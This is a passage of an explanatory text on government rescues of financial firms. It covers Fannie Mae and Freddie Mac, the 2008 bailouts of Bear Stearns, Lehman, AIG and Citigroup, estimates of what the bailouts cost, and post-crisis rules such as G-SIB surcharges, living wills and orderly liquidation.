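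Hedging can also create dangerous ties. Before 2008, American investment banks bought protection on subprime mortgages from specialised insurers whose other business exposed them to the same mortgages. The insurer AIG sold similar protection. Such a hedge fails in the event it is meant to cover, unless someone rescues the seller. A bank that bought it may have counted on a rescue or misjudged the insurer. Loan records look the same either way, so a better test would be whether banks cut their ties when a government withdrew its support.

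### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The search for political protection is easier to see at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies. They buy mortgages from lenders rather than lending to home buyers themselves. They pool the mortgages into mortgage-backed securities and sell these to investors with a guarantee against most losses from defaults. A lender that sells a $200,000 mortgage to Fannie Mae has $200,000 to lend again. The companies can also borrow money to buy mortgages and keep them, earning the difference between the interest rate on the mortgages and the rate on their debt.

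Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), private companies that federal law created for a specific purpose. Fannie Mae began in 1938 as a government corporation and became a GSE in 1968, and Congress created Freddie Mac in 1970. Their privileges included exemption from state and local taxes and from some securities rules (Inman 2004). The Treasury could also buy up to $2.25 billion of debt from each company, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress.

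That authority was tiny compared with the $1.1 trillion the two companies owed by the end of 2000, and it did not oblige the Treasury to buy anything. *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs*, a 2001 CBO study by Lucas and Phaup, quotes Alan Greenspan's observation that the companies' prospectuses said the government did not back their debt. Investors still lent to them at lower rates than to comparable private firms.

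To value this advantage, Lucas and Phaup compared the companies' borrowing costs with those of large financial firms, mostly banks, rated A or AA. They added up the savings over the expected life of each year's new debt. For example, a company that issues $100 billion of five-year debt at 40 basis points below what it would otherwise pay saves $400 million a year, which is worth about $1.7 billion today at an interest rate of 6 percent. They made a similar calculation for the mortgage-backed securities and added the value of the tax and regulatory privileges.

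Lucas and Phaup next estimated how much of the subsidy reached home buyers by comparing interest rates on mortgages small enough for the companies to buy with rates on larger ones. They concluded that the subsidy lowered mortgage rates by about 25 basis points, which saves a family with a $200,000 mortgage about $500 in the first year. They assumed that shareholders and others with a stake in the companies kept the rest of the subsidy.

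The Congressional Budget Office's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* put the total for 2003 at $23 billion, including the Federal Home Loan Banks, a related group of lenders. National Mortgage News reported the part that went to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac:

| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 2000 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Total subsidy | $10.6 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Passed on to mortgage borrowers | $6.7 billion | $13.6 billion |
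| Kept by the companies | $3.9 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Share kept | 37 percent | 32 percent |

Fannie Mae argued that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had exaggerated the subsidy and understated the benefit to home buyers. The CBO replied that an equally selective set of corrections would have made its estimate of the subsidy much larger. The estimates may overstate the subsidy because most of the comparison firms had lower credit ratings than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But lenders may have expected the government to rescue some of those firms too, which would make the estimates too low.

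Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have served the mortgage market mainly by guaranteeing securities, as Freddie Mac did at first. But from the early 1990s, Fannie Mae and then Freddie Mac increasingly used cheap debt to buy mortgages and keep them, and these holdings became a large and growing source of profit. Greenspan pointed out that the companies controlled how much of the subsidy they used by choosing how much to borrow. The companies could reply that buying mortgages helped when private money was scarce, as in Texas in the late 1980s. Lucas and Phaup accept that this supported local lending but doubt that it justified so much growth.

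### Lobbying against a stronger regulator

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent more than $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Much of that lobbying opposed closer supervision. In 2006 their regulator, a small agency called the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, reported that Fannie Mae's managers had used lobbyists to prompt an investigation of the agency while it was examining the company's accounts. The lobbyists had also tried to get Congress to cut the agency's budget until it replaced its director.

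Any company might resist a regulator that threatens its profits. A 2004 dispute over receivership, the procedure the FDIC uses for failed banks, provides better evidence about closure. The existing regulator could not put either company into receivership, and a bill backed by Senator Richard Shelby, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, would have given a new regulator that power. The companies opposed it. If a regulator could credibly close them, lenders would have had reason to expect that they might lose money. The committee amended the bill to let Congress block a receivership, the Bush administration objected to the change, and the bill died.

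The companies' opposition is some of the clearest evidence that a protected financial firm wanted to remain hard to close. They had more reason to want this than most banks did, because their business depended on borrowing as if the government stood behind them. Supporters of the amendment could still reasonably argue that Congress should have a say in closing companies it had created.

### The takeover of September 2008

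In July 2008, Congress finally created a stronger regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, with the power to place the companies in receivership. It also gave the Treasury temporary authority to support them without a fixed dollar limit. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated the expected cost of that authority at $25 billion, an average that included outcomes in which the Treasury spent nothing.

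Less than six weeks after the law took effect, mounting losses threatened both companies' solvency. On September 6 the new agency placed them in conservatorship, taking control but keeping them running. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, and later more, in return for senior preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9 percent of the common stock. The government replaced both chief executives and stopped dividends to existing shareholders, but holders of the companies' debt and mortgage-backed securities lost nothing.

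In the rescue, the government honoured a guarantee that, according to the prospectuses, did not exist. As at Continental Illinois, creditors were protected far better than owners. The Treasury put in about $190 billion and collected about $300 billion in dividends, most of it after a 2012 change that directed the companies' profits to the government. Shareholders sued over that change, and in July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a judgment of about $812 million in their favour, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*.

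Officials meant the conservatorship to be temporary, but it has lasted 18 years. Around the time of the takeover, the companies guaranteed almost half of outstanding American home mortgages, according to the Congressional Budget Office. By 2026 they backed roughly 70 percent of home loans, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the mortgage market plainly still depends on the companies.

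### Plans for a return to private ownership

In January 2025 the companies' regulator said it would seek comments on ways to end the conservatorships, as the Congressional Budget Office's *Seven Things to Know About CBO's Budgetary Treatment of Potential Changes* (2025) notes. That May, President Trump wrote in a social media post that he was working on taking both companies public, and promised that the government would keep its implicit guarantees. The promise gives lenders more reason to expect a rescue but does not make the guarantee explicit or bind a later president.

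Murray (2026) reports in *Federal Housing Chief Signals Administration May Skip Fannie, Freddie IPOs* that early plans involved selling 5 to 15 percent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's stock at a combined value of around $500 billion. By February 2026, Bill Pulte, the head of their regulator, was saying that the government did not have to sell shares at all. In June the president also made him acting director of national intelligence, which increased doubts about the plan.

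The main obstacle is the price of mortgages. In *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*, Delouya (2026) reports that experts warn investors would demand higher returns without an explicit promise of government help, and that home buyers would probably pay for them. The government could instead write the guarantee into law and charge the companies for it, though home buyers might pay much of that fee too.

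In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to deal with the ownership of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the next year or two, according to *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (Mueller, 2026). He said his priority was to keep the gap between mortgage rates and Treasury yields from widening. That aim makes it hard for the government to tell investors that it won't protect them. By November, *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie* (Pascus, 2026) described the effort as a failure.

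### Bank lobbying before 2008

In *A Fistful of Dollars* (2011), International Monetary Fund economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel matched the lobbying reports of a wider group of mortgage lenders with records of their mortgages. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage lending and securitization made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, and both their lending and the share of loans they sold to investors grew faster. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where these lenders had grown quickly.

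Lobbying on unrelated issues did not show the same link with risky lending, so the result does not simply reflect a difference between politically active firms and others. But much of the legislation at issue concerned how lenders could treat borrowers, such as limits on predatory loans. A lender that opposed such limits would have wanted to keep making profitable loans whether or not it expected a rescue.

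Igan and colleagues also found that lenders that had lobbied were more likely to receive bailout money, and that their shares rose when the government announced the bailout. Lobbying may have won them political goodwill, or their riskier loans may have left them in greater need of help. Even if lobbying improved a lender's chances in 2008, the lender may have hired its lobbyists years earlier to defeat a consumer protection bill. Opposition to a law that would have made a lender easier to close would be much stronger evidence that it wanted a rescue, but Igan and colleagues did not test for that.

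## What governments rescued in 2008 and what it cost

Between March and November 2008, American officials repeatedly had to decide, often over a weekend, whether to let a large financial firm fail. They helped a rival buy Bear Stearns, took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in early September, let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, took a majority stake in the insurer AIG, and put public money into Citigroup twice.

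### Bear Stearns in March

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the big Wall Street investment banks. It relied on repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a firm might hand over $100 of securities for $95 in cash and promise to buy them back the next day. Bankers had assumed that repo lenders would keep lending in a crisis, because the lenders could sell the securities if the borrower failed. In March 2008 these lenders abruptly stopped lending to Bear Stearns. The economist Laurence Ball notes in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016) that the reasons are still not entirely clear.

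Officials feared that lenders would stop lending to the other investment banks next, and that firms with derivatives contracts at Bear Stearns would all rush to replace those contracts. JPMorgan Chase was willing to buy Bear Stearns but not to take on about $30 billion of its mortgage assets. The Federal Reserve therefore lent about $29 billion to a new company that bought those assets, and JPMorgan agreed to bear roughly the first $1 billion of any loss. Bear Stearns's creditors lost nothing. Its shareholders received $10 a share for stock that had traded above $150 in early 2007, and its chief executive lost his job.

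The Fed also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which lent to investment banks against collateral. A member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, argued in Fortune (2015) that rescuing Bear Stearns was the original mistake because it led investors to expect that no larger firm would fail. The largest firms' credit spreads fell sharply after the rescue, which supports his account of what investors expected but does not show that letting Bear Stearns fail would have been safe.

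### Whether the Fed could have saved Lehman

Lehman Brothers was about 50 percent larger than Bear Stearns and had lost heavily on real estate. Its lenders and customers fled in the week of September 8. That weekend, officials nearly arranged a sale to the British bank Barclays, but British regulators would not approve it without a shareholder vote, which would have taken a month or two. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15. Its shareholders lost everything, and holders of its ordinary bonds lost more than half of what it owed them.

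Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, has said many times that the Fed had no legal way to save Lehman Brothers. The Federal Reserve Act let the Fed lend to an investment bank in an emergency only if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank making it. Bernanke says Lehman did not have enough collateral for the loan it needed.

Ball went through Lehman's accounts and disagreed. At realistic values, the firm had about $570 billion of assets and a similar amount of debt, $115 billion of it not due for at least a year. In the worst possible run, it would have had to repay the other $455 billion at once. It could have borrowed that from the Fed against all its assets, which were worth $115 billion more than the loan.

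This calculation depends heavily on the assets' sale price. The Fed would have lost money if Lehman had defaulted and the assets had sold for over 20 percent or so less than Ball's valuation, which is possible in a panic. But Ball thinks Lehman would have needed only about $88 billion to stay open for weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that the Primary Dealer Credit Facility accepted, so those assets could have lost almost a third of their value before the Fed lost anything.

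Records of officials' discussions are also evidence against the legal explanation. Ball found little discussion of Lehman's collateral before the bankruptcy, and none of any legal barrier. The New York Fed's general counsel later told the commission that policymakers had never seriously considered a loan to Lehman's parent company. The commission asked Bernanke for the dollar size of the collateral shortfall, but he did not provide it. Fortune (2014) cites emails in which the Fed considered a $200 billion loan as a gamble that might be worth taking.

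Eight days after Lehman's bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that officials had declined to commit public money because investors had had time to prepare. He later said this had been misleading. According to The Independent's *Bernanke*, he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission he had feared that admitting the limits of the Fed's power would make the panic worse. That fear is a plausible reason for hiding a legal obstacle, but it does not explain why the earlier records do not mention one.

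The Fed also closed off Lehman's other ways of raising cash. It refused to let the firm's London broker borrow from the credit facility, although a week later it let the London brokers of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch do so. Lehman's New York broker could pledge only assets it had held on Friday, September 12, so it could not gather collateral from the rest of the group.

Ball concludes that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson made the decision, although the law gave him no say over the Fed's loans. Critics had attacked Paulson for the earlier rescues, and he told colleagues, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." He and the Fed's leaders also underestimated the damage. HousingWire's *Crisis panel chair* reports that the commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, called the outcome "a conscious policy decision not to rescue the entity".

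The evidence favours the view that officials chose not to rescue Lehman. The law left the Fed to judge whether a loan was well enough secured, so it could have lent, though a cautious official could honestly have refused. Ball's claim that a loan would have carried negligible risk is less convincing. By his own figures, Lehman's assets exceeded its debts by at most $13 billion and may have fallen $2 billion short. A loan would have given Lehman time, perhaps enough for Barclays' shareholders to vote, but it would not have replaced the money the firm had lost.

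### AIG the next day

On September 16, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gave AIG an $85 billion credit line. AIG had sold large banks protection against defaults on mortgage securities, and its failure would have left them without that protection. According to SIGTARP's *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), an audit by the special inspector general for the government's main rescue programme, officials believed that AIG's collapse would greatly worsen the crisis and threaten the global financial system.

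AIG paid a very high interest rate on the Fed's loan, the government took about 80 percent of the company, and the chief executive lost his job. But AIG's creditors were safe, and the banks that had bought its protection on mortgage securities eventually received the full amount. The Fed accepted shares in AIG's own insurance subsidiaries as collateral. Ball points out that the value of those shares was highly uncertain and may have been less than the loan, which makes it harder to believe that weak collateral prevented the Fed from lending to Lehman.

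The panic after Lehman's failure led finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, to promise on October 10 that they would prevent the failure of systemically important institutions. In November Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, reminded other officials that they had told the world they would not let any major institution fail. Breaking that promise would have frightened lenders even more than Lehman's failure did.

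### Capital for nine banks in October

On September 29, the House of Representatives voted down a bill to let the Treasury buy troubled mortgage assets from banks, and the Dow Jones share index had its largest one-day fall in points up to that time. Congress passed a revised version on October 3, creating the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) with up to $700 billion. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which Congress had created to monitor the programme, recounts that the Treasury then dropped its original plan to buy troubled assets. Those assets were hard to value.

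The Treasury bought preferred shares in banks instead. These pay a fixed dividend and rank ahead of ordinary shares but behind a bank's debts. On October 14 it committed $125 billion to nine large firms. Each was to receive an investment equal to between 1 and 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. Citigroup had almost $1.2 trillion of risk-weighted assets and received the maximum. The shares paid a 5 percent dividend for the first five years, and the Treasury also received warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a set price.

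Officials described all nine firms as healthy and said the money would help them lend. They wanted to strengthen the whole banking system, and singling out the weak banks could have started runs on them. The firms kept their managers, and existing shareholders kept most of their stakes. But the nine lost a combined $40.9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2008, and within weeks Citigroup and Bank of America needed more help.

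### Citigroup's second rescue

Citigroup's share price fell from about $14 on November 3 to $3.77 on November 21. Corporate customers began to withdraw money, and the balance at one unit shrank by $13.8 billion in one night. The cost of insuring Citigroup's debt more than doubled in a week. Vikram Pandit, its chief executive, said the bank had enough capital and that its falling share price was the problem. Regulators partly disagreed. They had ordered Citigroup to improve its risk management that spring, and Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chairman, said the bank had serious problems of its own.

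Officials feared the wider damage that Citigroup's failure could cause. The bank had about $2 trillion in assets and some $500 billion in foreign deposits that no American agency insured. One of its units handled more than $3 trillion of transactions a day for companies and governments, including the Federal Reserve. Bernanke thought a failure could block cash machines and stop many employers from issuing paychecks. Citigroup also had derivatives contracts with a notional value of $35 trillion. The Fed's staff thought Citigroup's trading partners could replace these fairly easily in normal times, but perhaps not in November 2008.

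The officials considered putting Citigroup into a conservatorship, as they had done with the mortgage companies, but feared that investors would see this as nationalization. They rejected plans to buy its bad assets because pricing them would take too long. They also thought TARP had too little money left to stabilize the bank with capital alone.

At 3:36 on Saturday morning, November 22, Citigroup sent in its own proposal. It asked the government to guarantee all losses on $306 billion of troubled assets in return for $20 billion of preferred shares. The government rejected this and made an offer that Citigroup could take or leave. By January 2009 the two sides had settled on these terms for a pool of $301 billion:

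| Losses on the pool | Citigroup bears | Government bears |
|---|---|---|
| First $39.5 billion | All of it | Nothing |
| Next $5.6 billion | $0.6 billion | Treasury, $5.0 billion |
| Next $11.1 billion | $1.1 billion | FDIC, $10.0 billion |
| Anything further | 10 percent | New York Fed, through a loan secured only on the remaining assets |

In March 2009 an outside firm estimated that the guaranteed pool of Citigroup assets would lose $32.7 billion in its main forecast and $50.8 billion in a severe one. The government would pay nothing in the main forecast and about $10.1 billion in the severe one, with Citigroup bearing the other $40.7 billion. Citigroup also gave the government about $7 billion of preferred shares as a fee for the guarantee. Separately, the Treasury put $20 billion of new capital into Citigroup at an 8 percent dividend. Paulson chose that amount without any analysis specific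 to Citigroup.

Many of Citigroup's managers thought the terms too expensive and advised against accepting them. Citigroup agreed mainly because the deal would persuade investors that the bank would survive. As one New York Fed official told SIGTARP, the guarantee worked by convincing nervous investors that the government was taking the risk, even though most of it stayed with the bank. On the next trading day, Citigroup's shares rose to $5.95 and the yearly cost of insuring its debt fell from 4.6 to 3.6 percent of the amount insured.

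The relief did not last for shareholders. On February 27, 2009, the Treasury agreed to exchange its original $25 billion of Citigroup preferred shares for ordinary shares, and in March the share price fell below $1. The July exchange gave the Treasury about a third of the company. Lenders lost nothing, and Pandit kept his job, although Bair pressed for changes in senior management. Citigroup left the guarantee and repaid the additional $20 billion in December 2009, partly to escape limits on executives' pay. By then, Citigroup had borne all $10.2 billion of the pool's losses.

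SIGTARP found no sign that officials were wrong to think Citigroup's failure would be catastrophic, but it found that they relied as much on instinct and fear of the unknown as on objective criteria. Bair said the FDIC had no information of its own to check the New York Fed's warnings. SIGTARP wanted clear criteria for identifying systemic firms before the next crisis. Geithner answered that nobody can know which firms are systemic until the shock arrives, and that firms would adapt to any published criteria.

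### The Royal Bank of Scotland and Ireland

In 2008, the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had a balance sheet larger than Britain's yearly output. On October 7, its chairman told Alistair Darling, the finance minister, that the bank would run out of money within hours. The Bank of England lent to it in secret, and the government put in £45.5 billion of capital over the next year or so, eventually holding about 84 percent of RBS. The chief executive, Fred Goodwin, left, and shareholders lost most of their investment, but depositors and ordinary bondholders lost nothing. The government sold its last shares in 2025 and recovered about £10 billion less than it had put in.

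At the end of September 2008, the Irish government guaranteed by law the deposits and most of the debts of six banks for two years. The guarantee covered roughly €440 billion, more than twice Ireland's yearly output. The government believed that the banks were short of cash but basically sound, but they had made huge losses on property loans. The state eventually put about €64 billion into them, more than a third of a year's output.

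Investors began to doubt that the Irish state could pay its own debts, and in November 2010 it had to accept emergency loans from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. Almost half of the €64 billion went to Anglo Irish Bank, which mainly lent to property developers and provided few everyday banking services. Its shareholders lost everything and holders of its lower-ranking bonds took losses. But the government kept repaying ordinary bondholders even after the original guarantee expired, partly because the European Central Bank opposed imposing losses on them.

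### Three ways to count the cost

Estimates of what the American rescues cost range from a profit to a cost of more than $16 trillion. The simplest method is to subtract the money that went out from the money that came back. By December 2010 the Treasury had made about $12 billion on Citigroup: $6.9 billion from selling ordinary shares, $2.2 billion from securities it received for the guarantee, and $2.9 billion in dividends. In 2018 the news organization ProPublica put the government's total profit on TARP and the two mortgage companies at $97 billion.

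A rescue can have a cost even if the government makes a cash profit on it. Suppose a government puts $100 into a failing bank. The bank has an 80 percent chance of recovering and repaying $110 after a year, and a 20 percent chance of collapsing and returning $20. The average repayment is $92. A private investor might pay only $80 for the same claim, because the money comes a year later and the large loss would come in a deep slump. By paying $100, the government gives the bank and its creditors a $20 subsidy, even if the bank later recovers and the government makes a $10 profit.

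In October 2008, the Treasury accepted a 5 percent dividend from nine banks. Three weeks earlier, Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had demanded 10 percent to invest in one of them, Goldman Sachs. The Congressional Oversight Panel commissioned a valuation of the ten largest TARP investments as of the time they were announced, and found that the Treasury had received assets worth $66 for every $100 it spent. The panel estimated the shortfall on the first $254 billion at $78 billion. It added that the Treasury may have had good policy reasons to pay more than the market price.

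The economist Deborah Lucas extended this approach, known as fair value, to the other American rescues. She counted what private investors would have charged, at the time, to take on the risks that the government took. Lucas (2019), in *The financial crisis bailouts*, arrived at these figures:

| Rescue | Fair-value cost |
|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $311 billion |
| TARP | $90 billion |
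| Federal Housing Administration | $60 billion |
| Federal Reserve emergency lending | $21 billion |
| FDIC | $10 billion |
| Small Business Lending Fund | $6 billion |
| Total | $498 billion |

The bailouts cost about 3.5 percent of 2009 American GDP, according to Lucas's *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019). Most of that had little to do with ordinary banks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies, account for more than 60 percent, and another 12 percent comes from the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that had charged too little to insure mortgages. TARP supported carmakers and homeowners as well as banks. The Congressional Budget Office had valued the subsidy in TARP's first $248 billion at $64 billion, and Lucas estimated the cost of another $100 billion by assuming a similar subsidy rate, which added about $26 billion.

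The estimated cost of a rescue can depend even more on the date chosen than on the method. In 2006, when house prices were high, Lucas and Robert McDonald estimated the expected cost of rescuing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac over the next ten years at about $8 billion. The estimate made after the takeover was $311 billion. By 2014 the government had made a cash profit of $58 billion on the two companies. All three figures can be correct, because the first was estimated when a crisis seemed unlikely, the second during the crisis, and the third was measured after the housing market recovered.

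Fair value also has a weakness, because panic can push market prices below what assets will probably earn. A government that can wait might pay those prices, or even more, without expecting to lose money. Lucas replies that taxpayers bear any losses, often while the economy is still weak, so they should count that risk as private investors do. Even without this argument, the average loss still counts as a cost, $8 in the example above, so the profit in the good outcome is not a full measure of what a rescue costs. *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (Lucas 2024) finds that governments continue to understate these costs.

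Some commentators have overstated the cost by adding up every dollar the government put at risk, reaching totals such as $16.8 trillion. The Fed's emergency programmes exposed it to trillions of dollars of loans, but many of those loans were short-term and well secured, so they carried little subsidy.

Lost output is a much larger cost. The earlier estimate that banking crises have typically cost 15 to 20 percent of a year's GDP would imply a loss of $2.1 to $2.9 trillion for the United States, four to six times Lucas's total. But much of this loss came from the crisis itself and would have occurred whatever the government did. The benefit of the rescues is the additional output the country would have lost without them, which nobody can observe. Using a narrower measure, Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales estimated that the October package for large banks raised the value of the banks' shares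 and debts by $131 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $25 to $47 billion. They took this as evidence that the package had prevented wasteful bankruptcies, although much of the gain went to the banks' own investors.

### Saving a function and saving a firm

Officials wanted Citigroup to keep processing payments and its customers to keep access to their money. Those goals did not require paying its bondholders in full or keeping its chief executive. But capital absorbs losses before any lender does, so a government that adds capital to keep a bank open protects all of its creditors, including those whose losses would have harmed nobody else. Lucas concludes that creditors without collateral or insurance were the largest direct winners from the American rescues, while shareholders often lost nearly everything.

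In two cases that September, officials kept a service going without saving the firm that owned it. On September 25, regulators closed Washington Mutual, the largest insured bank ever to fail in the United States, and the FDIC immediately sold the bank's branches and deposits to JPMorgan. Customers kept access to their money, while shareholders and many bondholders lost heavily. Officials kept Lehman's New York broker open for three days after its parent went bankrupt. The Fed lent the broker between $20 billion and $28 billion, and Barclays then bought a large part of the business.

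These separations worked because each business had a ready buyer and operated mostly under one country's laws. The FDIC already had the power to take over and sell Washington Mutual, a domestic bank. It had no such power over AIG or Citigroup's parent company, and no buyer could have taken on operations in more than 100 countries in a weekend.

Officials also did not know exactly what Citigroup owned. Its computer systems could not readily combine records from around the world. After the November 2008 rescue, the bank replaced about $100 billion of the assets it had first proposed for the guarantee, mostly because they did not meet the government's conditions. The two sides did not settle the final list until November 17, 2009, almost a year after the weekend when officials would have had to decide which parts of the bank to save.

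## Rules meant to let large banks fail

In the earlier example, a rescue cost the government 30 and a failure would have cost the country 100, so the government always paid. After 2008, governments tried to change this. Requiring large banks to hold more capital makes failure rarer, but if a bank fails anyway, officials still face the same choice between 30 and 100. New legal powers and loss-absorbing debt could make failure bearable by bringing its cost below 30. A limit on size might do the same, because a smaller bank usually causes less damage. The United States and Europe relied on extra capital and better ways to handle a failure, and the US Senate voted down a limit on size.

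### Scoring banks by the damage they could do

International regulators score large banks on the damage their failure would do, however unlikely that failure is. The banks with the highest scores are called global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* (2019), a chapter of the international banking standards, five categories have equal weight:

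| Category | Weight | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 percent | Total exposures, including some commitments that are not on the balance sheet |
| Cross-border activity | 20 percent | Claims and debts outside the home country |
| Interconnectedness | 20 percent | Business with other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | 20 percent | Payments, safekeeping of clients' securities, and help with issuing shares and bonds |
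| Complexity | 20 percent | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale |

For each measure, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a large sample of banks. A bank with 3 percent of the total gets 300 points. The committee averages the measures within each category and then averages the five categories. A revision that applied from 2021 added trading volume and included banks' insurance subsidiaries, according to Mondaq (2018).

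The committee's example is a hypothetical bank that scores 250 for size, 208 for interconnectedness, 392 for complexity and 63 for cross-border activity. The bank also looks after a fifth of the securities in the sample, which pushes its average for substitutability to 837. But the committee caps that category at 500, so the bank's final score is 283 instead of 350.

The committee added the cap because the category was raising scores more than intended for banks that dominate payments, safekeeping and underwriting. This reason is questionable, because the cap lowers the scores of banks whose services are hard to replace. Officials feared Citigroup's failure in 2008 largely because nobody else could quickly take over its payments business.

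A score of 130 puts a bank on the list, and each further 100 points moves it into a higher band. The bands carry capital surcharges of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. In that total, a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond of the same size. The hypothetical bank's surcharge is 1.5 percent, and without the cap it would be 2 percent. If the bank had €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the cap would reduce the capital it must hold by €5 billion.

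The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, publishes the list of global systemically important banks each November. The 2026 list has 29 banks, and JPMorgan Chase is the only one with a 2.5 percent capital surcharge, according to Gandel's *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026). BNP Paribas's surcharge rose from 1.5 to 2 percent, while that of Japan's MUFG fell from 1.5 to 1 percent. Regulators try to keep the 3.5 percent band empty as a warning to banks that might grow into it, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026).

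The surcharge resembles the tax on size that Chari and Kehoe proposed, and it uses a better measure of harm than size alone. But each bank's score is based on its share of a worldwide total, so if every bank doubled its business, no score would change, even though each failure could do more damage.

The Federal Reserve sets the surcharges for American banks under its own rule (Federal Reserve, 2015). It identifies the banks by the same five categories and then calculates each surcharge twice. The second calculation replaces substitutability with the bank's reliance on short-term borrowing, the kind of funding that lenders withdrew from Continental Illinois and Bear Stearns. The bank has to meet the higher of the two results.

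### Living wills

The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest banks to write living wills, which are plans for closing or restructuring them in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve (2025) describes them as strategies for resolution under bankruptcy, so a bank cannot simply assume that the government will step in with special powers. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The bank identifies the services whose sudden loss would harm others, such as payments, and the subsidiaries that provide them.
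2. It works out which staff, computer systems, contracts and cash those subsidiaries need to keep running.
3. It chooses a strategy, such as selling some subsidiaries and winding down others, and estimates how much capital and cash this would take.
4. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plan. If they find a serious deficiency and the bank does not fix it, they can require more capital, restrict the bank's growth and eventually order it to sell businesses.

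In April 2016 the agencies rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. Wells Fargo had still not fixed its plan by December, so the agencies barred it for several months from setting up foreign banking units or buying firms other than banks.

In their latest review, announced on May 22, 2026, the agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). They also concluded that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had fixed earlier weaknesses in their plans for derivatives. In every previous round, the agencies had found a shortcoming or deficiency in the plan of at least one of the eight American banks, according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq.

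The banks may have improved, since they had run exercises in selling assets quickly and drawing on backup sources of cash. But a bank that writes its own plan wants to pass the review with little effort and knows far more about its business than the reviewers do. The agencies relied partly on checks by the banks' own risk managers and auditors when they decided that the four banks had fixed their derivatives problems. The commentary also mentions staff shortages at the agencies and a wider push for deregulation, either of which could make the review easier to pass.

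Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, thought the agencies were still asking for too much. He abstained when the FDIC's board voted on the letters, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026). In a January speech, he had called for less frequent plans and for regulators to withdraw their existing guidance or put it out for public comment. He argues that planning has become a complicated compliance exercise and that a giant bank's failure would probably not follow any plan written in advance. FDIC Chairman Travis Hill has also said he wants to reconsider parts of the process with the Federal Reserve.

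Gould is probably right that no real failure would go as planned, which is a good reason not to require long descriptions of one imagined crisis. But officials would need a list of the bank's assets and a forecast of its cash needs in any failure, so his point is a weaker argument against making a bank show that it can produce them within hours. Citigroup took almost a year to settle which assets its 2008 guarantee covered. The agencies plan more tests of these abilities when they review the next full plans, due in 2027.

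### Taking over the parent company

Bankruptcy might be too slow for a large financial group, or the group might find no one to lend to it while the case went on. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act therefore created the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which gives the FDIC the power it lacked in 2008 to take over a bank's parent company. To use it on a banking group:

1. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board recommend it.
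2. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, determines that the company is failing, that an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability and that no private rescue is available.
3. If the company objects, a federal court has 24 hours to review the decision. If the court does not rule in time, the takeover goes ahead.
4. The FDIC becomes receiver. It must remove the managers responsible for the failure and impose losses on shareholders and then on unsecured creditors.

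Using Dodd-Frank's Orderly Liquidation Authority requires votes similar to those for the systemic risk exception of 1991, but its purpose is almost the opposite, because it obliges the FDIC to make creditors bear losses. Dodd-Frank also barred the Federal Reserve from designing an emergency loan for one failing firm, as it had done for AIG. The government has never used the Orderly Liquidation Authority.

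The FDIC's preferred way to use its power to wind down a failing banking group is called single point of entry. A large American banking group has a parent company that owns the bank, the securities dealer and the other businesses. The parent borrows from bondholders and passes the money to these subsidiaries. When a subsidiary suffers a large loss, the parent cancels some of the subsidiary's debt to it or gives the subsidiary more capital. The parent takes the loss and becomes insolvent, while the subsidiary stays solvent.

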